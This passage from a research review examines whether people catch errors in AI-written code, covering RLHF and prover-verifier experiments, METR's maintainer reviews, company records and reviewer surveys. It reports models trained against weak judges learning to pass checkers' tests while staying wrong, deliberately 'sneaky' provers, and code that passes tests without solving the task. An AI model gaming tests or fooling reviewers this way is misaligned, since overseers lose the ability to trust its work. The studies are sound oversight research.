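DeepSeek-Coder's simpler Python functions tended to have more warnings about the design of functions and classes. The correlations between complexity and warnings ranged from −0.29 to −0.45, depending on the measure. Improta and colleagues think this is because the model often produced skeleton classes and other structures that it never used. Unused structures make code untidy, but they are much less dangerous than code that makes an incorrect payment.

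They also measured how predictable the code was by replacing names and values with placeholders, training simple statistical models on each author's code, and testing how well those models predicted the next symbol. AI code was more predictable than human code in all three languages, which might make it easier for reviewers to follow. In Python, however, the more predictable functions from DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder had slightly more warnings, often because the two AI models repeated the same faulty pattern.

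On CQBench, the 600 functions written by Opus 4.8 had 933 defect warnings, almost the same as the 947 in the human versions. However, 30% of its functions had a security warning, compared with 23% of the human ones. The difference was largest in Python, where 7.5% of its functions had a high-severity warning, versus 1.5% of the human versions. Common causes included code that could let an attacker run commands on the computer.

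These percentages don't represent ordinary work, because CQBench selected tasks on which AI models had already done badly. For a task to be included, at least two of the older models had to produce code with three or more warnings each and a type of problem in common, while the human code only had to be valid and reasonably substantial. Opus 4.8 wasn't used to select the tasks, but it may share weaknesses with the older models, which would make it look worse relative to people than on a random sample.

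Improta and colleagues recommend that reviewers look less for excessive complexity and more for what the code leaves out, such as input checks and error handling. These omissions can even improve the code's complexity score. If a model wrote the earlier bank function without the check for frozen accounts, the function would be two lines shorter and its cyclomatic complexity would fall from 4 to 3. A reviewer who didn't know that the bank could freeze accounts could understand every remaining line and still miss the defect.

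## Experiments in which people check AI output

To test whether people notice mistakes, researchers ask them to judge work that the researchers already know to be right or wrong, and count how often they misjudge it. Analyser warnings and complexity scores don't measure this. Two experiments from 2024 compared people's judgements of AI output from before and after training, and each found a kind of training that made the output harder for people to judge.

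### Learning from a weak judge

Wen and colleagues tested the effects of RLHF on two tasks. For programming, ten computer science or electronic engineering students, all experienced in Python, judged programs written to solve algorithm puzzles. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. The puzzles came from a benchmark, and a program counted as correct if it passed all the benchmark's tests for its puzzle, 34 on average. For question answering, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage. They could read the model's argument for one of the answers. Groups of three to five people with no time limit had determined the right answers beforehand.

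The checkers did not know which version of a model had produced an output, and nobody judged the same question twice. Checkers earned more for accurate verdicts. A confident verdict on a program, for example, paid $9 if it was right and $1 if it was wrong.

Both models were small, with seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings of programs to train on, so they based the reward on how people had checked programs in a pilot study. Those people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so training rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with a person's verdicts, compared with 0.63 between two people's verdicts. For question answering, they trained one version on a reward learned from human verdicts on similar arguments, and another on a reward learned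 from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two chatbots' answers.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong verdicts before RLHF | Wrong verdicts after | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Question answering, verdicts on similar arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
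| Question answering, Chatbot Arena | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |

The models hardly improved at either task. The last two columns give the miss rate, which Wen and colleagues calculated from questions that both versions of a model got wrong, so harder questions can't explain the increase. On the programming task, approval rose by 14.3 percentage points and wrong verdicts by 14.4. Since the share of correct programs barely changed, almost all the extra approvals must have gone to wrong programs. In one of the question-answering tests, people were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

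Nine of the ten checkers made more mistakes on programs from the trained model, although with so few people the result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). They had not become careless, since they spent slightly longer on these programs (558 seconds on average, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

Before RLHF, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test that a checker wrote. After RLHF, they could pass all three to five of a checker's tests. For one puzzle, the program written after RLHF passed every test its checker tried but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The program written before RLHF failed its checker's first test, although it passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests. Wrong programs written after RLHF also had fewer helper functions and higher cyclomatic complexity. Checkers who couldn't follow the nested loops and conditions had to rely on their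 tests, which the model had learned to pass.

The trained model also avoided mistakes that people look for first. In one puzzle, cinema tickets cost 25 rubles, customers pay with notes of 25, 50 or 100, and the program must determine whether a clerk who starts with no money can give everyone change. The untrained model's program read the previous two customers' notes without making sure that there had been two, and checkers spotted this easily. The trained model's program did make sure of this. It was also wrong, but it passed all five tests that a checker wrote for it.

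Wen and colleagues then repeated the training but rewarded the model only for a correct answer or a program that passed all the benchmark's tests. On a subset of 160 questions, correctness improved and the miss rate rose much less than it had under the weaker rewards. People checking programs became more confident, and their confidence was better justified.

The experiment therefore shows the effect of training a model against a weak judge, not the effect of capability, because the misleading models were no more capable than before the training. A stronger model might find more ways to satisfy a weak judge, but Wen and colleagues did not vary model size. They also did not test professional reviewers, who may have more than ten minutes and an existing set of tests.

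### Solutions that a weaker model can check

A model's work can also become harder to check while the model really does improve. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) found this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, when they trained GPT-4-family models at OpenAI on school mathematics problems with known answers. As a remedy, they tested training the model to write solutions that a much weaker model can check. By their definition, a checker can verify a solver's work if the solver's solutions are all correct, the checker accepts them all, and it would accept no wrong solution from any other model of the same type. Real models meet this definition only approximately.

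The solver is called the prover and the checker the verifier. In the main experiment, the verifier's initial training had used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. The training goes as follows:

1. The prover writes several solutions to each problem, some of which contain ordinary mistakes.
2. The verifier learns to give correct solutions higher scores than wrong ones.
3. The prover practises two roles, which its instructions assign at random. In the "helpful" role, it earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the "sneaky" role, it earns them for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.
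4. The researchers replace some of the solutions in the verifier's training data with the new ones, so that the same tricks are less likely to work again. Both models then restart from their original state, and steps 2 and 3 repeat with the updated collection, which stays the same size.

The reward depends on how the verifier's score for a solution compares with the average for the same problem and role. A helpful solution that scores 0.8 above average earns 0.8 if it is correct and loses 0.8 if it is wrong. The signs are reversed for a sneaky solution. Any solution that scores below average loses 1, even if it suits the role, as a correct helpful solution does.

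Early sneaky solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones could be almost entirely sound. One later solution answers a problem in which two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet of rooms, using paint that costs $50 a gallon and covers 400 square feet per gallon. The solution adds up the areas correctly but gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. Every other step is valid, but because of this error the solution rounds up to four gallons instead of three and charges each flatmate $100 instead of $75.

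To test whether people benefited, Kirchner and colleagues asked 75 contractors to judge solutions within 45 seconds each, without a calculator or scratch paper. Each person saw equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions from each version of the model and did not learn whether their verdicts were right. The researchers excluded four people who did no better than chance, and collected 15,983 verdicts.

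Kirchner and colleagues compared the helpful prover with a model trained only to get the right answer. That model became the most accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and late in training many were unintelligible. According to OpenAI's summary of the research, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors on its solutions as on less optimized ones. They also took longer, and their accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not solve reliably. After the prover-verifier training, people judged the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as those of the original model. However, the helpful prover achieved only half of the improvement in accuracy that came from training for correctness alone, a shortfall the researchers call a "legibility tax".

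OpenAI's figure combines wrong solutions that people accepted with correct ones that they rejected, so it isn't a miss rate. It may also exaggerate how often people were misled. The researchers counted a solution as correct if its final answer was right, but told the contractors to judge the whole solution. A contractor who rejected garbled reasoning that happened to end in the right number was therefore counted as wrong.

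The method also depended on the gap between the two models. It worked when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions were poor. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover solved problems well but people found its solutions hard to judge, although this finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause of either failure. If the gap was the cause, a company couldn't make solutions easier for people to check just by choosing the strongest available verifier.

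The two 2024 experiments had different results from training for correctness alone. Wen and colleagues found that it misled people much less than RLHF did, while Kirchner and colleagues found that it made solutions hard to judge. Both results are plausible if this training rewards neither persuasiveness nor clarity. In Wen and colleagues' question-answering task, people often found the correctness-trained model's arguments unconvincing and answered that they were unsure. The experiments also differed in how people checked the work. Wen and colleagues gave people ten minutes to judge programs and let them run the code, whereas Kirchner and colleagues' contractors had 45 seconds and could only read the solutions.

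The legibility tax may be avoidable. Kirchner and colleagues trained the model to make its working readable, which may have limited its reasoning. They suggest letting one model solve the problem however works best and training another to write up the solution for people. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* develops this idea with a "translator" model that turns a finished solution into a form that less capable systems can check. This suits mathematics, where a clear proof is enough even if the solver found the answer another way. For software, the translator would have to rewrite the program itself, because a clear explanation alongside unreadable code might not match what the code does.

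Other later studies used AI models instead of people to check the output. One was the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, described earlier, which covered fifteen models.

### Complex code and authorship labels

The programs that misled Wen and colleagues' checkers were both more complex and better at passing simple tests, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) tested complexity directly in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*. They asked 385 people to review a code change that included a suggested revision, which they could accept or reject. The researchers knew which revisions were correct, and varied the code's complexity and whether a label attributed the revision to a person or an AI.

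Singh and colleagues found that reviewers accepted incorrect revisions significantly more often when the code was more complex. As earlier sections described, complexity does little to help predict where the bugs are in human-written code once length is known. This result suggests that complexity can still matter by making people miss bugs. The result doesn't show whether a long change made of many simple functions, like the typical answer from Claude Opus 5, would have the same effect as one complicated function.

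The AI label had no statistically supported effect on reviewers' decisions, and it didn't measurably change the effect of complexity. Other experiments with labels have had mixed results, and *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them. In a 2020 study by Huang and colleagues, 37 students accepted pull requests slightly less often when the label named a machine as the author, but the machine was an automated repair tool that predated modern language models.

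In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024), Tang, Chen and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 28 students as they looked for and repaired bugs in code written by GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant. Students who knew an AI had written the code did better. They also seemed to work harder, using tools for tracing code an average of 4.6 times, compared with 2.8 for the other students, although this difference was not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.078).

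*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) better separated the effect of the label from the effect of the code. The researchers planted faults in code that people had written before October 2021, and labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool called CodeForgeAI. People spent more time when they saw the label, but it did not change how closely they examined the code. They may have spent some of the extra time reading the label, which included a timestamp and the prompt that had supposedly produced the code.

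In surveys, reviewers report a much stronger reaction. Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners the same questions about human and AI pull requests, and 61.1% said they required more evidence for the AI ones. If they still had doubts about a change, 19.4% would block it when the author was human and 43.9% when it was AI. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers whether they would accept a change without asking for more explanation if it had passed its automated tests. For changes that reorganize code without altering its behavior, 146 people were less willing to accept the AI's version than a human's, and 21 were more willing. The true difference may be smaller, because the question about AI always came second and referred specifically to a human explanation.

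Reviewers may be describing how they think they should behave. They may also mean pull requests in general, where an AI author can't answer questions or take responsibility later, whereas Singh and colleagues tested a single revision. In either case, an experiment that lasts about an hour can't show whether people check less carefully after months of working with a reliable coding agent, as research on automation bias suggests they would.

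### Developers who inherit AI-assisted code

Code that is hard to understand should also be hard to extend. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI assistance affects how easily other developers can extend code. It had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. One group added a feature to a Java web application, some with AI assistants and some without. Each solution then went to a new developer, chosen at random, who had to extend it without AI. The main measure was how long this took.

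The new developers showed no significant difference in completion time or in the quality of the result between AI-assisted and other code. The study measured quality with CodeHealth, a score that falls when a file contains features such as deeply nested conditions. CodeHealth is a product of CodeScene, where Borg works. In the first group, the median completion time was 30.7% shorter with the assistants than without them.

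This is reassuring about assistants that complete lines or answer questions, which developers mostly used at the time of the experiment in late 2024. A person had usually read and adapted the code from these assistants before handing it on. A coding agent may submit code that nobody has read. Borg and colleagues note that their study predates the spread of agents, and they name excess code and developers' loss of understanding as risks for future research to examine.

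The experiment may also have missed some differences. Participants in the first group chose whether to use AI, so those who used it may have differed in skill from those who didn't, although the researchers adjusted for Java experience in part of the analysis. Many of the later developers took breaks, and the researchers largely replaced the recorded times with the developers' own estimates. Extending a program also differs from reviewing it, because a developer can add a feature quickly without noticing a bug in the code next to it.

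### Five models and the same maintainers

Unlike these experiments, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compared successive generations of models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, took pull requests that five models had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. The benchmark counts a solution as correct if it passes automated tests. Four people who maintain three of the projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 of the AI pull requests and decided whether they would merge them. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each one.

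The maintainers also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had already merged, and accepted 68% of them. METR used this as the baseline, so a model with an acceptance rate of 34% would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI pull requests that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower in the maintainers' reviews than on the tests.

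METR also estimated each model's "time horizon", the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, measured by how long a person would need to do the task. The models are in order of release.

| Model | Time horizon by automated tests | Time horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
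| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The gap appears to widen as models improve, but METR considers only its existence well established. In the adjusted scores, maintainers' acceptance improved 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test results, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, leaving out GPT-5, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, far too uncertain to show a trend.

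The maintainers' reasons for rejecting code also changed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases in which its code passed the tests without properly solving the problem. Claude Opus 4 often produced working code of poor quality where earlier models had failed outright, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved the quality. GPT-5 wrote noticeably worse code than the Anthropic models by the maintainers' standards. Maintainers had less to object to in code from the later Anthropic models, although all five of these models are now more than a year old.

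The study shows that maintainers catch many problems that tests miss, but it did not measure how many problems maintainers miss. It used their decisions as the measure of success, so a pull request with an unnoticed bug counted as good. If newer models had become better at producing convincing errors, their scores would have gone up. The changes were also small, averaging about 17 lines in the human versions, and the maintainers could not run the projects' usual automated checks.

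In other respects, METR's design resembles the ideal study described at the start. The same maintainers judged unlabeled work from several models on the same tasks. They sometimes saw the same problem more than once, but METR found no sign that this made them stricter or more lenient. They also recorded how long each review took and how confident they were, though METR did not publish a comparison of these figures between models. The study had no independent list of defects. No published experiment seems to have given the same reviewers work from successive generations of models and counted the errors they missed.

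## Company records and surveys of developers

In an experiment, researchers decide how much code each person reviews, but at a company AI can change that amount, and people may review differently in response. At one company that set out to double its output with AI, the number of pull requests tripled and people commented on a smaller share of them. In a study of 655 firms, those that adopted coding agents later had longer reviews with more comments. Neither study found a clear fall in quality, but neither measured how many defects reviewers missed.

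### Comparing before and after

Both studies use a staggered difference-in-differences design, which relies on people or firms starting to use AI at different times. In an invented example, firm A adopts a coding agent in March and firm B in September. In February, the average review takes 10 hours at both firms. By June, it takes 16 hours at A and 12 at B, which doesn't have the agent yet. The estimated effect of the agent is A's increase of 6 hours minus B's increase of 2 hours, or 4 hours.

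The estimate is right only if A's reviews would also have slowed by two hours without the agent, an assumption called parallel trends. Researchers can check whether review times at the two firms changed by similar amounts before March, but not how A's would have changed afterwards without the agent. If A also started work on a new product in March, the four hours would include the effect of that product.

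A simple version of the method can also go wrong when B adopts the agent. Suppose the agent slows B's reviews by two hours between August and November, while A's slow by another three because its developers are giving the agent more work. Comparing B with A gives 2 − 3 = −1, which wrongly suggests that the agent made reviews an hour faster. Newer methods compare adopters only with firms that haven't adopted yet, but few such firms remain once almost everyone has adopted.

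He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, estimated how many more pull requests developers opened once they started using AI, and the results varied considerably with the method. Their simplest model gave an increase of 42%. Allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month reduced this to 22%. Two methods that compared adopters only with developers who hadn't yet adopted gave 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. All four figures treat adoption as a single step. The main estimate, which also counted the gains that came with accumulated use, was 46%.

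### A company that tripled its pull requests

These estimates come from a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set engineers a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per person within a year, and the company paid for coding tools without limits. He and colleagues followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer opened 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

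The number of pull requests rose by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The average grew only about 16%, partly because there were fewer tiny changes. Lines changed per developer rose by a factor of 2.4, compared with about three at Meta.

Between early 2025 and April 2026, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a substantive review, meaning one with a written comment, fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about 50%. But there were 310 pull requests in April 2026 for every 100 in early 2025, so on that scale the number with substantive reviews rose from about 39 to 65. The number approved without comment rose from about 50 to 150, and the number that nobody reviewed rose from about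 11 to 99.

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This suggests that people had little time for more careful reviews and handled the extra work with quick ones. Automated reviewers took on much of the rest, and the share of pull requests they covered rose from about 19% to 84%.

The fall in human review is only a trend at one company. The staggered design can't show that AI caused it, because automated review reached all the developers at about the same time, so there was no comparison group. The company may also have had other reasons for changing how it reviewed code.

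He and colleagues could compare AI-authored pull requests with others more closely. After the company's management announced the target, the AI-authored ones were longer, with a median of 66 lines against 41. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, and after adjusting for size, the AI-authored ones received 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to be merged or closed after the first human review. They did not go through more rounds of revision, so reviewers may have been asking for explanations more than corrections. They may also have been more complex in ways that size doesn't capture.

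Human review became less common for all code as the volume grew. AI-authored pull requests were just as likely as others to get a human review, so reviewers don't seem to have given AI code less scrutiny.

The time within which the company finished 90% of its pull requests, measured from the first saved change, rose to nearly 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. For those that received a substantive review, the figure peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. The company became faster overall by sending fewer changes through careful review.

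### What reverts and bug fixes can show

If thinner review had let many more bad changes through, developers would probably have had to undo or repair more of them. Reverts, the pull requests that undo earlier ones, made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests than before, but their number rose. He and colleagues estimate that at April 2026 levels of AI use, the average developer opened 1.4 times as many reverts and 1.8 times as many pull requests of all kinds.

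Follow-up fixes are harder to interpret. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code within a week of merging an AI-authored pull request than within a week of merging another pull request. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, and the two increases did not differ significantly. Developers who merged AI-authored changes seem to have been busier in general. The measure is also crude, since the same developer opened a bug fix within a week after about 45% of all pull requests, and many of those fixes must have been unrelated. It also leaves out fixes by anyone else.

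Bug fixes per developer grew to 2.6 times their earlier number, faster than any other type of work. AI may have helped the company clear a backlog of old bugs, or developers may have been repairing new bugs in AI-written code. He and colleagues had no records to distinguish these explanations. They conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but they don't rule out a slower decline or an increase in serious incidents, for which they had no data.

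Even if the rate of visible defects stayed stable, reviewers could have become less effective. The same number of defects can escape when a better model makes fewer errors but reviewers miss a larger share of them. The company's records could look the same if neither the code nor the reviewing had changed.

### After new model releases

Anthropic released three models during the study: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. If greater capability increases the volume of work, developers who used AI should have pulled further ahead of the others after each release, but He and colleagues found no clear sign of this. The estimated extra gain was about 18% after Sonnet 4.5, zero after Opus 4.5 and negative after Opus 4.6, and none of these results was statistically significant. As a check, they also tested a made-up release date in August 2025 and found an apparent gain of about 10%.

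This is weak evidence that better models made no difference. After the release of Opus 4.6, only 36 developers had a month without recorded AI use, so there were few people to compare with. The comparison also couldn't detect any improvement that reached everyone in the same month. The share of AI-authored pull requests rose most steeply after the release of Opus 4.5, which could mean that developers trusted a better model with more work, but the company was encouraging them to use AI more at the same time. The test measured the number of pull requests, so it couldn't have shown whether newer models' errors were harder to find.

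### Longer reviews at 655 firms

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a much larger study, found that review became slower and more thorough. It used records from Jellyfish, whose software tracks the activity of engineering teams, to compare firms that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted them late or not at all. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing of adoption depends largely on how long security checks, legal approval and small trials take, which has little to do with how fast a firm is growing. A constant difference between cautious and bold firms would cancel out, but the comparison would fail if firms tended to buy coding agents just before taking on more work.

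The paper's results have changed between versions. Jellyfish summarized a preliminary version. Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026) summarized the November 14 version, and *Produktivität mit KI* (2026), a German podcast episode from Software Architektur im Stream, reports the same sample as that version. The figures below are for coding agents, except those from the preliminary version, which covered AI coding tools in general.

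| Version | Sample | Lines of code | Pull requests | Finished work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary | 500 firms, 100,000 engineers | | | No significant increase in features |
| August 2026 | 718 firms, data to March 2026 | up 30% | up 23% | No significant increase in completed tasks |
| November 2026 | 655 firms, 720,542 engineers, data to August 2026 | up 44% | up 35.7% | Completed tasks up 13.7%, borderline significance |

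The effects were larger in the November version than in the August version. The November version covers five more months, during which firms had access to better models and gained more practice with agents. But the set of firms also changed, so the increase can't be attributed to capability alone.

In the November version, the time from submitting a pull request to approval rose by 56.1% after firms adopted agents. Both the wait for a reviewer and the review grew longer. Comments per pull request rose by 38.6%. With 35.7% more pull requests, that would mean about 88% more comments in total (1.357 × 1.386 = 1.88). Longer pull requests explain little of these increases, since lines of code per pull request rose by only about 6% (1.44 ÷ 1.357 = 1.06). In the August version, a larger share of pull requests also needed revision.

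Together, these results suggest that changes submitted after adoption had more problems, or that reviewers looked at them more closely. AI review tools may have written some of the comments, since 79.1% of the firms had adopted them, but people still did most of the reviewing. Chen and Stratton estimate that labor spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labor spent on review rose by 43.4%.

Hiring more reviewers may not remove the delay quickly. In 82.8% of reviews, the reviewer already knew the code, and a new employee would need time to learn it. A company can run short of people who know the code well enough to judge changes, even if each change is no harder to judge than before.

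Bug reports per developer did not change significantly after adoption, though the estimate was a slight fall. Woodruff had argued days earlier that most teams respond to AI by approving changes without proper review, but withdrew the claim after reading the paper. Woodruff thinks the queue grew because reviewers were catching poor code and sending it back. The rise in revisions fits this explanation, but the study didn't count the defects that reviewers caught or missed. Users may also take months to find and report a bug.

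Woodruff cautions that firms that pay for engineering analytics may be more disciplined than most, and that the study has no data on incidents such as outages. In one of Chen and Stratton's 21 interviews, an engineer described outages caused by AI-generated changes. The engineer's company now requires a senior colleague to approve AI-generated code.

### Why review thinned at one company and intensified elsewhere

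| | One company | 655 firms |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 3.1 times as many | 35.7% more after adopting agents |
| Human review | Substantive reviews down from 39% to 21% of pull requests | Review labor up 43.4% |
| Comments | 9% more on AI-authored changes than on others | 38.6% more per change after adoption |
| Time | AI-authored changes 20% slower from first review to merging or closing | 56.1% longer from submission to approval |
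| Signs of quality | Share of reverts slightly lower | No significant change in bug reports |

In both studies, AI use was associated with slower reviews and more comments. The studies differ mainly in that one company stopped carefully reviewing many of its changes, while the average firm spent more effort on reviewing.

Growth in volume is one likely reason. A team with 36% more pull requests can move some people from writing code to reading it, as Chen and Stratton estimate firms did, but a team with three times as many would have to find far more time for review. The company's target may have added to the pressure, because it counted merged pull requests and did not reward careful review.

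The firms may also be at different stages. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the queue first grew longer, as it did at the average firm, then shortened as more changes bypassed substantive review. Other firms could follow the same path if their output keeps growing. Some of the 655 firms in the average could already be giving fewer changes a substantive review.

Firms have a strong financial reason to speed up review. In a simulation by Chen and Stratton, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its current pace, and by 341.4% if it speeds up as fast as coding. Woodruff worries that managers will speed up review by loosening approval rules. Better tests and smaller changes could also shorten the time to approval, and a manager who tracks only that time couldn't distinguish these improvements from looser rules.

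### Reports of many more incidents

Faros AI, another company that sells engineering analytics, published much more alarming figures in March 2026. *The bottleneck didn't disappear. It just changed its address* (2026), a post on NetForemost's marketing site, quotes Faros as finding that under high AI adoption, code churn rose by 861% and median review time by 441%. Faros may also be the source of a reported 242.7% rise in incidents per pull request, although *The Bottleneck Moved* (2026) credits that figure to Google's 2025 DORA report on software development.

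An increase of 242.7% means 3.4 times as many incidents per pull request. Incidents could rise this much at a firm while bug reports barely changed. Suppose a firm has 1,000 bug reports and 10 incidents a month. If incidents rose to 34 and each additional incident led to one bug report, reports would rise by only 2.4%. The number of reverts might not reflect the increase either, because engineers often fix a fault with new code instead of undoing the old change.

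The difference could also come from the method. At the company He and colleagues studied, pull requests per developer rose by 109%, but the main estimate of AI's effect, after accounting for changes that affected everyone, was 46%. If the Faros figures are simple comparisons of periods or teams with low and high AI use, they also include the effects of everything else that differed. For example, the teams that use AI most may be building new products, which could have more incidents with or without AI.

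Large percentages can also come from small starting values. A median review time that rose from one hour to 5.4 hours, for example, would have grown by 441%. Adding the same 4.4 hours to a 20-hour average would lengthen it by only 22%. Without the starting values, a reader can't tell whether reviews at Faros's customers were delayed more than those in the other studies.

Faros sells tools for tracking the effects of AI, so it benefits if customers worry about those effects. Jellyfish has a similar interest, but independent economists analysed its data, and Chen and Stratton state that the company checked their manuscript only for proprietary information. The incident figures are a reason to collect better data on outages, but they aren't strong enough to outweigh the other two studies, which were not designed to detect incidents.

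### What reviewers find hard

Company records show how long a review took but not what the reviewer found difficult. Rahman and colleagues, whose survey found that most reviewers demand more evidence for AI pull requests, also asked what makes those requests harder to approve. Of the 225 people who answered, 158 (70%) described them as harder. Many gave more than one reason.

| Difficulty | Share of the 158 |
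|---|---|
| The change may not fit the wider project or its unwritten rules | 40.5% |
| The purpose is unclear, or the submitter may not understand the code | 29.7% |
| No author can explain the change and take responsibility for it | 29.7% |
| The code looks right but may contain subtle errors | 29.1% |
| The code is needlessly complex or repeats existing code | 27.2% |
| The change is too large, or there are too many changes | 26.6% |
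| The tests or explanations are weak or misleading | 15.8% |
| The change may create security or legal problems | 9.5% |

Only about a quarter mentioned size or volume. Most of the other difficulties would remain even if a reviewer had a single short change and plenty of time. The most common one concerns information that isn't in the change, such as the fact that the bank in the earlier example can freeze accounts.

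Reviewers also reported relying on different evidence for human-written and AI-written changes. For human-written changes, 41.0% said that tests of the risky behavior most often convinced them to approve, and 28.5% said that being able to reason through all the critical cases themselves did. For AI-written changes, 23.8% chose tests and 55.2% chose their own reasoning. Some respondents complained of superficial AI-generated tests.

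Reviewers were less likely to say they ask for clarification about complicated logic when the author was an AI (50.0%, against 70.9% for a human author). They were more likely to say they run or inspect the tests (65.0% against 52.1%) and rewrite part of the code themselves (20.5% against 11.1%). Checking an answer is usually easier than finding one, but rewriting the code loses much of that advantage. If reviewers do what they say, these methods could account for some of the extra time in the company records.

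Of the respondents, 64.9% initially trusted AI-written code less than human-written code, and the gap in trust was only slightly smaller among those who had reviewed more AI pull requests. This could mean the distrust is justified, or that reviewers seldom learn which of their suspicions were wrong.

### What people say and what they do

The 239 respondents are not a random sample of reviewers. Rahman and colleagues found many of them through open-source projects and others through LinkedIn, and people with strong views about AI may have been more willing to answer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, mentioned earlier, reports the same number of responses and the same breakdown by country and experience. The two papers appear to use the same survey, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

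A larger sample doesn't remove the problem. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey at Microsoft, analysed 2,590 responses from only 9% of the people invited, and 6% finished the survey. Some developers were asked to recall how reviewing had changed since people began writing code with AI, and those who are now overloaded may remember earlier reviews as easier than they were. Everyone who had never used AI for review answered the questions about challenges, while the others were randomly assigned either those questions or a set about using AI. The answers about challenges therefore overrepresent people who review without AI.

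People's behavior can also differ from what they report, including how ready they say they are to block AI-written changes. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) found in an experiment that the author's seniority biased reviews but disclosing AI use did not. This agrees with the earlier result from Singh and colleagues.

In the company records, the 9% increase in comments on AI-authored changes fits the extra scrutiny that people report, but the growth in approvals without comment does not. A reviewer could truthfully report taking more care over difficult AI changes while approving many others without comment.

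Confidence is an especially poor guide to missed errors. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which 47 people completed security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure. The participants were writing code rather than reviewing it, but reviewers who answer a survey can likewise describe only the subtle errors they caught or heard about later.

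## Evidence from public repositories

Unlike the records of private firms, the history of a public repository, which holds a project's code and its past changes, is open to anyone. Researchers can therefore follow AI-written changes for months after a project accepts them. They have found that developers write far more code after adopting AI agents, and that the developers' projects become more complex. People review AI-written pull requests about as often as human-written ones in the same repositories, but they leave fewer comments on the AI-written ones.

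### Three kinds of tool

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, comes closest to comparing generations of AI tools. The oldest tool was autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types. The newer ones were agents that work alongside the developer, such as Claude Code, and agents that finish a task alone and open a pull request.

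Demirer and colleagues matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similar developer who never did and who had opened a pull request on the same date a year earlier. A comparison group from the same year might have included people who used AI without leaving a public trace. The table below shows the average increase in weekly output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The last column counts only the agents' own submissions, relative to the developer's earlier output.

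| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer | Agents working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests opened | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured |

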